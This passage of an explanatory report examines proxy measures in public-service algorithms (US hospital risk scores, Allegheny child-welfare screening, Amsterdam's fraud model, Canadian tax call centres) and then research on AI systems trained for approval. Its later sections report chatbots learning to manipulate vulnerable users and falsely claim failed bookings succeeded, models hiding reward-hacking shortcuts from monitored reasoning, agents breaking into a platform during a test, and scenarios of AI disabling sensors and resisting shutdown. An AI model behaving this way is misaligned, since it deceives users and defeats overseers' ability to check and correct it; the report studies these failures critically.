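The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, and laboratory results showed that they had worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure.

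The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with the bills would have found little error. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive.

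A simplified example shows why an accurate model produced this result. Suppose treating one chronic illness costs $2,000 a year for patients who get all the care they need, and $1,600 for patients who miss a fifth of it. Treating someone with four illnesses who gets full care costs $8,000, and so does treating someone with five illnesses who misses a fifth of their care. A model that predicted costs perfectly would give both patients the same score, so making the model more accurate would not help the sicker one.

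### Replacing the label

To measure how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The middle columns show this group's share of all patients' costs and illnesses. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
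|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on illness instead of total cost almost doubled the share of Black patients. Compared with the total-cost model, the model trained on avoidable costs found more of those costs, more of the illness and 50% more Black patients. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would have done better with avoidable costs as the label, even if it had no interest in racial fairness.

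The paper's abstract reports that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

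The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The change required no new kind of model and no new data. However, the test used past records, and the paper describes putting the improved version into use as a goal, so it does not show that any patient got more help.

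Later work has mostly refined the lesson from the same case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how a model's inputs matter when its label is distorted. For instance, including distance from a specialist clinic might improve predictions of cost, because people who live far away go less often, but make the model worse at finding sick people. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a statistical test could identify the distorted cost label from a sample of only 1,024 patients. The test chose between the same three labels, so it helps only if someone has already recorded a better one.

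*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national analysis largely resolves the single-centre concern, though other companies' products could have larger or smaller gaps. A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because it includes only illnesses that doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in illness may be wider than the study found.

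### Screening reports about children in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, received 15,768 reports about children's welfare in 2017. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. County staff decide whether to investigate about three-quarters of reports, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Since August 2016 they have consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20 based on county records, including jail bookings and public mental health treatment.

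The original version predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether there would be a new report about the child within two years if it did not. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that staff saw only the highest score from either model for any child in the case. If a child scored 4 for removal and 18 for a new report, staff would see only the 18. According to *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023), children in custody disputes got high scores for new reports because people kept calling about the same issue.

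Critics objected that the tool predicted what the child protection system would do, not whether a child would be harmed. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county replied that a judge decides on removals after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, and that new reports come from the community. This reply is partly fair, but a judge can rule only on the cases that county staff bring. Suppose 100 children in each of two districts live in equally dangerous homes, and caseworkers ask a court to remove 30 in the first district and 20 in the second. If the judge always agrees, a model trained on removals will rate the risk to children in the first district 50% higher.

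Reports from the community have their own bias. The county acknowledges that racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage, and that a model predicting new reports would over-represent black children. It also found that the scores for new reports were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect, and staff said that many high-scoring calls did not look worth investigating. In late 2018 it therefore stopped using new reports as a label and kept only removal. As in the health case, people identified a bad label by comparing it with a measure closer to the goal, and replaced it.

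The second version also gave the score more influence. If a report scores above 17 and involves a child under 16, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the score and documents why. If it scores below 11 and every child is at least 12, staff normally don't investigate. High scores lead to more investigations and possibly more removals, which can start a feedback loop. During the first evaluation, the county hid the scores from the staff who decided whether to open a case after an investigation. Hiding them weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it, because an investigator can't recommend removing a child from a family nobody has visited.

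### Evaluations for and against the tool

The county's best evidence that the score measures danger comes from hospital data. Of children with the highest removal score, 0.65% later had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. Children with higher scores from the second version also had more hospital visits for other injuries, including those from abuse. Removal is therefore a reasonable proxy for danger on average, though it could exaggerate the danger in some families. These results don't show that using the tool protects children.

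Researchers at Stanford University looked for such an effect by comparing about 31,000 children reported before the tool arrived with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The overall rate of investigation did not rise. A larger share of the children investigated needed further action, by the researchers' definition, and the gap between black and white children in opened cases narrowed. However, children whose reports the county did not investigate were as likely as before to be reported again, and the researchers found no sign that individual staff had become more consistent.

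A second Stanford evaluation, which the county summarised in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), used abuse reports as a comparison because the county must by law investigate them all, whatever the score. For neglect reports and others that the tool scores, removals and repeat reports both fell. For abuse reports, repeat reports rose and removals fell by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount. The county concludes that the tool and related policy changes may have reduced removals.

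A statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other don't establish that the two falls differ. The later period, from October 2019 to March 2021, also includes the first year of the pandemic, when teachers probably reported fewer cases of neglect because schools were closed. The most important reason for caution is that removals and repeat reports are the county's own labels. Fewer removals could mean that children were safer or that staff had become less willing to act.

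The evaluation found that 92% of the racial gap in opened cases had disappeared, and a separate study of Allegheny data put the figure at 91%. However, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the tool's own decisions were racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding them. These findings are compatible because the evaluations measured what staff did with the tool, while the evidence of bias concerns the tool's decisions alone. They suggest that making decisions automatically from the score would be a mistake.

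The strongest evidence on whether such tools protect children comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in a Colorado county. Teams of social workers could consult a similar score for some reported families but not others. The model predicted removal from home, as in Allegheny, but the researchers judged the results by hospital records. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation was the same.

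Teams with the tool did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that they spent less effort searching for a family's history and more on what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills think the teams may have looked for children whom an investigation would help, who are not necessarily those at greatest risk. If so, the score, which was trained on a flawed label, did good partly because the teams didn't follow it too closely.

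The trial is part of a research programme led by the tools' developers, though the researchers registered their plans in advance. Hospital admissions for injury are rare, so the 21% figure needs to be confirmed elsewhere. The pandemic disrupted an earlier trial in another county, leaving it too small to settle the question. But biased records would not easily explain the Colorado result, because social workers do not control who is admitted to hospital.

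Allegheny still uses its tool. In October 2026, the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience "harm" within two years. According to the county's documents, the second version of the tool predicts removal from home. Staff who relied on the web page could easily mistake this proxy for harm itself.

### Decisions without a model

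Child protection agencies without such a model still have to choose which reports to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), about two-thirds of American states use a version of a manual tool called Structured Decision Making, and most of the others use checklists. The people who fill these in have to judge danger from a caller's account and the agency's records, so these methods also depend on proxies.

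Before 2016, child protection staff in Allegheny County declined to investigate one in four of the children whom the model would have placed in its highest-risk group. When they did investigate children with such scores, half were in foster care within two years. Staff also investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those investigations led to a removal. The comparison favours the model because it measures staff decisions against the outcomes the model was trained to predict. Still, investigating so many families with such a low chance of removal suggests that there was room for improvement.

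In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the score investigated Black children with low scores less often, with no detectable increase in harm, though only 4% of the children in the trial were Black. The model seems to have reduced a human bias, even though it was trained on records shaped by human decisions.

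However, people do not reliably correct a bad label. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors' knowledge of their patients made almost no difference to the racial gap. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%, so a better score would have helped much more than relying on doctors' judgement did.

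### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier welfare algorithms when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an account of the project. They based it on several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, which the city had released in response to a public records request.

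The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists extensive safeguards for the model: a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post and so a weaker source, adds that the model used 15 criteria that the city considered non-sensitive. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people inspect how each criterion affects a score.

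Testing still showed that the model unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to the blog, and the city responded by reweighting the training data. Reweighting makes some past cases count for more and others for less, so that the model's errors fall more evenly on different groups. The city then tried the revised model on live applications, where the blog reports that it was unfair to Dutch nationals and women. Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supports reporting projects, confirms that bias against women remained in the pilot and that the city scrapped the system as a result. The register lists the system's end date as September 2023.

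Such a reversal could happen because the correction was too strong, or because the people applying during the pilot differed from those in the old data. In a small pilot, it could also happen by chance. Suppose a model wrongly flags 60 of 500 honest women and 45 of 500 honest men. The women are a third more likely to be flagged, but a difference that large would arise fairly often even if the model treated both groups alike.

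Reweighting also does not correct the label. A fraud model usually learns from past investigations, and investigators find mistakes only in the applications they examine. If they examined migrants' applications more closely, the records will contain more of migrants' mistakes, however the developers weight them. To get a better label, a city would have to investigate a random sample of applications thoroughly and train the model on the results.

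MIT Technology Review reports that Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check found the system neither fair nor effective, which was a good reason to stop. Unlike Australia's Robodebt scheme, Smart Check never got beyond a pilot. But stopping doesn't mean that the city's staff choose applications more fairly without the model. Finding out would require running the same tests on their decisions.

### Answering taxpayers in Canada

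Unlike the scoring systems described so far, call centres and chatbots deal with the public directly, so how managers judge them can affect whether people get help at all. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays benefits, received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, tested whether callers got correct answers, a check that few audits of call handling include.

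Between February and May 2025, the auditors rang the agency 167 times with general tax questions. They also checked 153 recordings of real calls, some about the caller's own account.

| Subject | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recordings, general questions: accurate | Recordings, account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
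| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% is alarming, but it covers only general questions, which made up about a fifth of the calls that agents answered. If that share holds for individual taxes, overall accuracy there would be about 78% using the test calls (0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 93%) or 84% using the recordings. The agency's staff had rated accuracy and quality above 87%. The auditors rechecked a sample of these reviews and found that the staff had overlooked mistakes, especially incomplete answers. For business taxes, the staff had rated every call in the sample accurate and complete, while the auditors judged only half of them complete.

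The agency gave its agents little reason to be careful. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. An agent who guessed quickly could lose at most 9 points for being wrong, but one who spent five more minutes looking up the answer risked up to 22.5 points for call length. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which rewarding one task leads agents to neglect another, although here the agency measured both tasks and chose the weights itself.

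Managers had similarly distorted access to the service. In 2017, the agency's target was to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, which it met by blocking many callers before they could join the queue. It later relaxed the target to 65% within 15 minutes. In autumn 2024, it resumed sending some callers to automated services with no option to speak to anyone. This happened to 8.6 million calls in 2024–25, up from 1.4 million the year before. Even so, agents answered only 18% of calls within 15 minutes.

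Over the same year, calls handled by the automated services doubled from 7.1 million to 14.2 million. If the agency had judged its telephone system by how many calls it kept away from staff, this increase would have looked like a great success. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it had surveyed callers from fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who failed to reach an agent.

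Its website also has a chatbot, Charlie. The auditors asked it six questions and it answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. The auditor general, Karen Hogan, told MPs that Charlie's score made it a little more accurate than an agent on personal taxes, according to Castanet's *Tax agency looking at AI, training to help call centre staff*. Six questions are far too few to support that comparison, and only two of them concerned individual taxes. The other tools' result suggests that a chatbot could answer such questions better than Charlie did.

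Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* explains that Charlie gives answers from prepared scripts, so it could not have learned to turn people away. The agency has since expanded a separate chatbot that uses generative AI. Western Standard's *CRA chatbot gave wrong answers 10% of the time* describes internal records that seem to concern this newer chatbot, though the article calls it Charlie. The headline is misleading because the 90% accuracy figure in the records was a target. Of the users who left feedback, 36.4% were satisfied. Annoyed users may have been more likely to respond, but many users asked to speak to a person, and officials noted that people expected the chatbot to resolve their problems rather than point them to information.

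A chatbot judged by the number of calls it avoids can improve its score while solving fewer problems. Suppose 100 people use one. It solves the problem for 40 of them, 30 give up and 30 ring an agent, so it has avoided 70 calls. A new version solves the problem for only 35, but the telephone number is much harder to find, so 45 give up and 20 ring. The number of calls avoided rises to 80. There is no evidence that the Canadian agency has used this figure as a reward to train a chatbot.

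By October 2025, the agency had passed its target for the share of calls it answered, and it promised to give accuracy more weight in staff evaluations by September 2026. *The level of service you can expect from the CRA* (2026) reports that its agents were 92% accurate, again according to the agency's own reviewers. But complaints about the agency rose by 27% in 2025–26 (Niari, 2026, *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report*). The increase doesn't prove that the call centres got worse, because the complaints also covered slow processing and publicity about the audit may have encouraged more people to complain.

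None of these audits and records measures whether people's problems were solved. A correct answer may be useless to someone who asked the wrong question or couldn't follow the instructions. Auditors could check some outcomes directly. For parents who asked how to claim child benefit, for example, auditors could look up whether eligible families were receiving the money three months later, and compare parents who had used the chatbot with those who had reached an agent or given up.

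## Experiments on AI models rewarded for approval

Canada's tax chatbot, Charlie, couldn't learn to turn people away because it was scripted. Finding out whether other systems would learn to do so requires training one by reward and observing its behaviour. Researchers have done this with language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, usually with people's approval as the reward. These experiments are the closest available evidence for Christiano's forecast, although none took place in a police force or a benefits office.

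### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. OpenAI then trains the model on examples of ideal responses, according to a company description quoted by Willison (2025). Training by reward comes next. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

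Developers can also use ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or down, or score the result itself, for instance by running a program the model wrote to see if it works. Users usually know whether they liked an answer, but they may not know whether it was correct.

All of these rewards are proxies. Ratings are especially easy to influence, because an answer can change what the reader believes and therefore how they rate it.

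### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from users' ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already given it safety training. Language models played all the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down, and training made the well-rated responses more likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

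| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Supporting what the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
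| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with more training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

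The booking conversations are the most relevant to public services. Users couldn't see the booking tool, so they couldn't tell that it had failed. Sometimes the chatbot told them the booking had gone through, and sometimes it questioned whether they should travel at all. A user who decides not to travel has no failed booking to complain about. An online crime-reporting service trained the same way might respond to a technical fault by telling a burglary victim that her report had gone through, or by suggesting that a stolen laptop was hardly worth reporting.

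### Targeting 2% of users

It is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards bad advice, especially about personal problems, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some users did. Background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible.

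This would be hard to notice in a real service. If an inspector read 100 conversations chosen at random, about two would involve a vulnerable user, with a 13% chance that none would. Any bad conversations she found could easily pass for isolated mistakes. Satisfaction scores wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the users who receive the harmful advice give it a thumbs up.

This kind of targeting might be easier for a public body's chatbot than for most others. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A benefits chatbot may have the claimant's file, including their health, debts and whether they have ever appealed against a decision. If it were rewarded for receiving few complaints, it could learn to be careful with people who appeal and dismissive with people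 who don't.

### Remedies that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests, which measured flattery and offensive language, were already poor at detecting the problem. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

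The second remedy used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This worked better, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users might never have suspected anything was wrong, whereas they would eventually have discovered a false booking.

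The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning where the user couldn't see it. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer, but an auditor who relied on these explanations would have judged the model far too favourably.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the users and chose settings in which they expected trouble. They concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The study shows that a model can learn to manipulate people who reward it for doing so, but not how many real people would reward manipulation. It also found no sign that longer conversations made things worse, though training on them was too unstable to tell.

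### Persuading people that wrong answers are right

Experiments with real raters have found a milder form of the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about a long passage and to write short programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and compared these judgements with the known solutions.

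Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the models better at convincing people, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about passages and by 18.3 points for programs. Among other things, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

The short time limit probably made the raters easier to mislead, but many people who use public services are in a weaker position. A taxpayer who asks whether she can claim an expense doesn't know the right answer and has no passage to check the reply against. She may learn the right answer only months after rating the call.

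Wen and colleagues knew the solutions, so they could also train models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passage questions, the reward did not encourage clear explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and people often marked themselves as unsure. An agency that chose between two chatbots by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that was wrong more often.

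### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Both experiments are dated because they used small models that are far less capable than today's systems. But in 2025 a similar failure occurred in a product that 500 million people were using every week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect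 stronger. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is hard to tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings reward alone.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests measured flattery specifically. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style. Some of them said the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, had liked it.

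The A/B tests were a poor check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If a model learns to please users at the expense of good advice, users' approval is the measure least likely to show the damage. The testers' unease was a better warning because it didn't depend on users' thumbs ratings, but it was much less precise than the approval figures.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

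OpenAI could act quickly because the flattery was obvious to users around the world, who complained publicly, and because it had an earlier version ready and needed nobody's permission to restore it. These conditions would not help much with a chatbot that misled 2% of its users and satisfied the other 98%. The episode is good evidence that rewarding a model for approval can distort a real product even when the developer tests it beforehand. It gives little support to the idea that such a system can suppress complaints, because complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it.

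### An accidental penalty at Google

The closest parallel to hidden crime comes from a mistake in training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating, for instance by getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning. A model can avoid that penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

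Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

How much the model's behaviour really improved depends on what the second pair of figures is a share of. Suppose it is the share of all shortcuts, on a comparable set of tasks, and the model took 100 shortcuts before the penalty:

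| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 88.8 | 34.6 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 19.8 |
| Total | 100 | 54.4 |

On this reading, the total number of shortcuts fell by about 46%, less than the written reasoning would suggest, and the number of hidden shortcuts rose by more than three-quarters. If the figures are shares of all tasks, hidden shortcuts rose by about 25 per 100 tasks, and the total would have fallen only if the model had initially taken shortcuts openly on more than 41% of tasks.

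The calculation is the same as for recorded burglary, except that the share of shortcuts the model mentions replaces the reporting rate. In the table, that share falls from 89% to 64%.

The comparison is imperfect because the model was writing about its own conduct. It was more like an officer who leaves things out of his notes than a system that discourages a victim from calling, and nobody outside the training run lost a chance to complain. But the mistake shows that training can reduce the reporting of a problem without anyone intending it. Police forces have more to fear from that than from a deliberate plan, which somebody might leak.

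Google must have had some way of detecting shortcuts other than the model's own account, because it counted ones the model didn't mention. It gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Its safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company also avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal. A police force could similarly keep the results of its crime-recording audits out of any score used to train its call-handling software. Otherwise the software might learn to satisfy the auditors.

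### Imperfect monitors and newer models

Developers sometimes penalise a model when a monitor catches it breaking a rule. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses how this can fail when breaking the rule earns more than following it, even after the expected penalty. Training can then teach the model to treat the rule as an obstacle to get around.

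For example, suppose a police call-handling system earns 10 points for every call that ends without a crime report. If it treats callers properly, 60% of calls end that way, so it averages 6 points a call. If it wears callers down with questions, 90% do, and it averages 9. A monitor deducts 50 points each time it catches the system doing this. Wearing callers down is then the better strategy if

9 − 50 × (chance of getting caught) > 6

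which is true whenever the chance is below 6%. A monitor that catches 10% of cases makes proper treatment pay better, by 6 points to 4. But if further training makes the questioning subtle enough that the monitor catches only 5%, wearing callers down pays 6.5 points and is the better strategy again.

The police force could double the penalty for a violation, but that would also double what the system gains by evading the monitor. Baum argues that better monitoring helps but doesn't remove this incentive, so more training can make a system less safe. The argument identifies when a system would gain from hiding a violation, but it doesn't predict how often a real model will find a way to do so.

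Baum wrote partly in response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This is some evidence that models much more capable than those of 2024 will go to great lengths over a score, though the agents were seeking information about the scoring, not anyone's approval.

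The evidence on the newest models is mixed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and both accounts could be right, since a model can stop breaking rules and still tailor its answers to the grader.

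Developers can evidently reduce the cheating they know how to test for, but this is less reassuring for public services, where a failure may not show up in the conversation. For example, a victim who has decided not to report a burglary might say "thanks anyway" and hang up.

### Work that nobody can easily check

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. A developer can use a proof checker to decide whether to reward a model for a mathematical proof, and the checker will reject an invalid proof however persuasively it is written. There is no such check for helping a frightened person decide what to do about a violent partner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

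If they are right, this supports part of Christiano's argument. Most of what the public wants from the police is open-ended, but the figures used to judge the police are easy to count. A computer can instantly verify that a call ended without a crime report, but a researcher might need several interviews to find out whether the caller was safer a month later. Training would therefore tend to make AI better at lowering the number of crime reports before it made it better at keeping people safe, which is the widening gap Christiano predicted.

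Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Police forces and welfare offices buy software slowly, and most of what they have bought so far predicts, sorts or drafts. This gives them time to choose better measures, though Bristol's experience suggests that such organisations can also be slow to check the software they use.

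No police force or welfare agency is known to have trained a model directly on complaints. But a public body could end up with a system shaped by approval without training one. It might buy a general chatbot whose developer had trained it on users' ratings, and Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. It might also try five versions of a chatbot and keep the one that drew the fewest complaints, much as OpenAI relied on its A/B tests. Choosing among five versions explores far fewer possibilities than training over thousands of conversations, so it is much less likely to find an elaborate form of manipulation, but it could still easily favour a version that hides the complaints form.

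A buyer could test for some of this before signing a contract. It could send a chatbot the same burglary report from a confident caller and from a hesitant one, and compare how often each received a crime number. Such tests might miss a weakness that depends on details nobody thought to vary. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most reliable way to find these weaknesses is to look at conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer has. A public body would therefore need a right to inspect them, and should negotiate for it before buying the system.

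## How failures came to light and what it took to stop them

A public body that finds a fault in a system it has bought must get the system repaired or removed. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within three days. The Australian government had legal advice against an automated debt scheme in late 2014 but kept it going until November 2019. Christiano's forecast would come true only if correction became harder still, until people could no longer do it.

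### Why a failing system might stay in use

Christiano's 2019 essay says little about why people would leave a harmful system in place. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) proposes five mechanisms, beginning with short-term incentives. A police chief may know that her software is unfair, but if recorded crime rises when she drops it, her career will suffer. No chief gains by dropping the software alone, even if everyone would be better off with all of them doing so. Another is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from a system weaken the rules on it, for example by lobbying. It may also be unclear whether the system does more harm than good. This favours keeping it, because its defenders can point to improved figures while its critics may have only a sense that something is wrong.

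Clarke expects incentives, capture and ambiguity to delay a correction. Dependency could make the delay much longer. A police force that no longer trains crime analysts can't easily go back to using them, and if AI ran most of the economy, switching it off might cause social collapse.

The last mechanism is resistance from the systems. A system scored on how safe people feel would lose points if someone shut it down, so it would have a reason to resist. Clarke thinks its methods would depend on how general it was. He imagines a police system with one day to minimise complaints. It would gain nothing from a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, but it might offer better protection to people who didn't complain.

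Clarke's evidence comes from history. In nineteenth-century New Zealand, for instance, Māori tribes without guns were at the mercy of tribes that had them. Each tribe therefore had good reason to trade with the British, though Māori as a whole lost control of the country. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same pressures did not lead to lock-in. His police example is weaker. Citing a podcast, he writes that recorded crime in New York fell 80%, while officers put the real fall at about 40%. But for homicide and car theft, records kept outside police control match the larger fall.

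### Sensors that never report trouble

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a society that checks its systems carefully but still fails to avoid lock-in.

In the story, AI runs factories, investments and defence in ways that people can no longer follow, so they judge it by results. The early failures are crude, such as a factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by auditing the auditors, installing more cameras and penalising any system whose good results later turn out to be false. The systems learn to avoid anything that would eventually lead to a report of trouble.

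For a long time, the easiest way to keep the record clean is to prevent trouble. But machines also build and maintain the cameras, and eventually they can disable every sensor at once. Their training hasn't taught them to prefer a safe city to a perfect record that shows one. By then human watchdogs can't help, because AI systems trained to look for alarming stories always find some, and people can't tell which are true.

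Christiano doesn't present this story as his main prediction. He writes that alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. He places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of these.

In a police version, a force might discover that its call-handling system has been discouraging reports. The force adds a victim survey to the system's score, and the system learns to influence what victims say in the survey. The force then adds hospital records. Both measures were outside the score at first, but once they counted towards it, the system could raise its score by corrupting them. A force can avoid the first few steps by keeping some measures out of the score, though officials would still be tempted to choose whichever system did best on those measures.

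*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, a government could ignore a strike or a protest with few consequences, much as some governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxpayers' consent. Citizens might keep their votes and still lose much of their influence. The argument concerns a future economy, but it may be a reason to look closely at how governments correct mistakes that affect people who have little influence today.

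### Flawed software and flawed people

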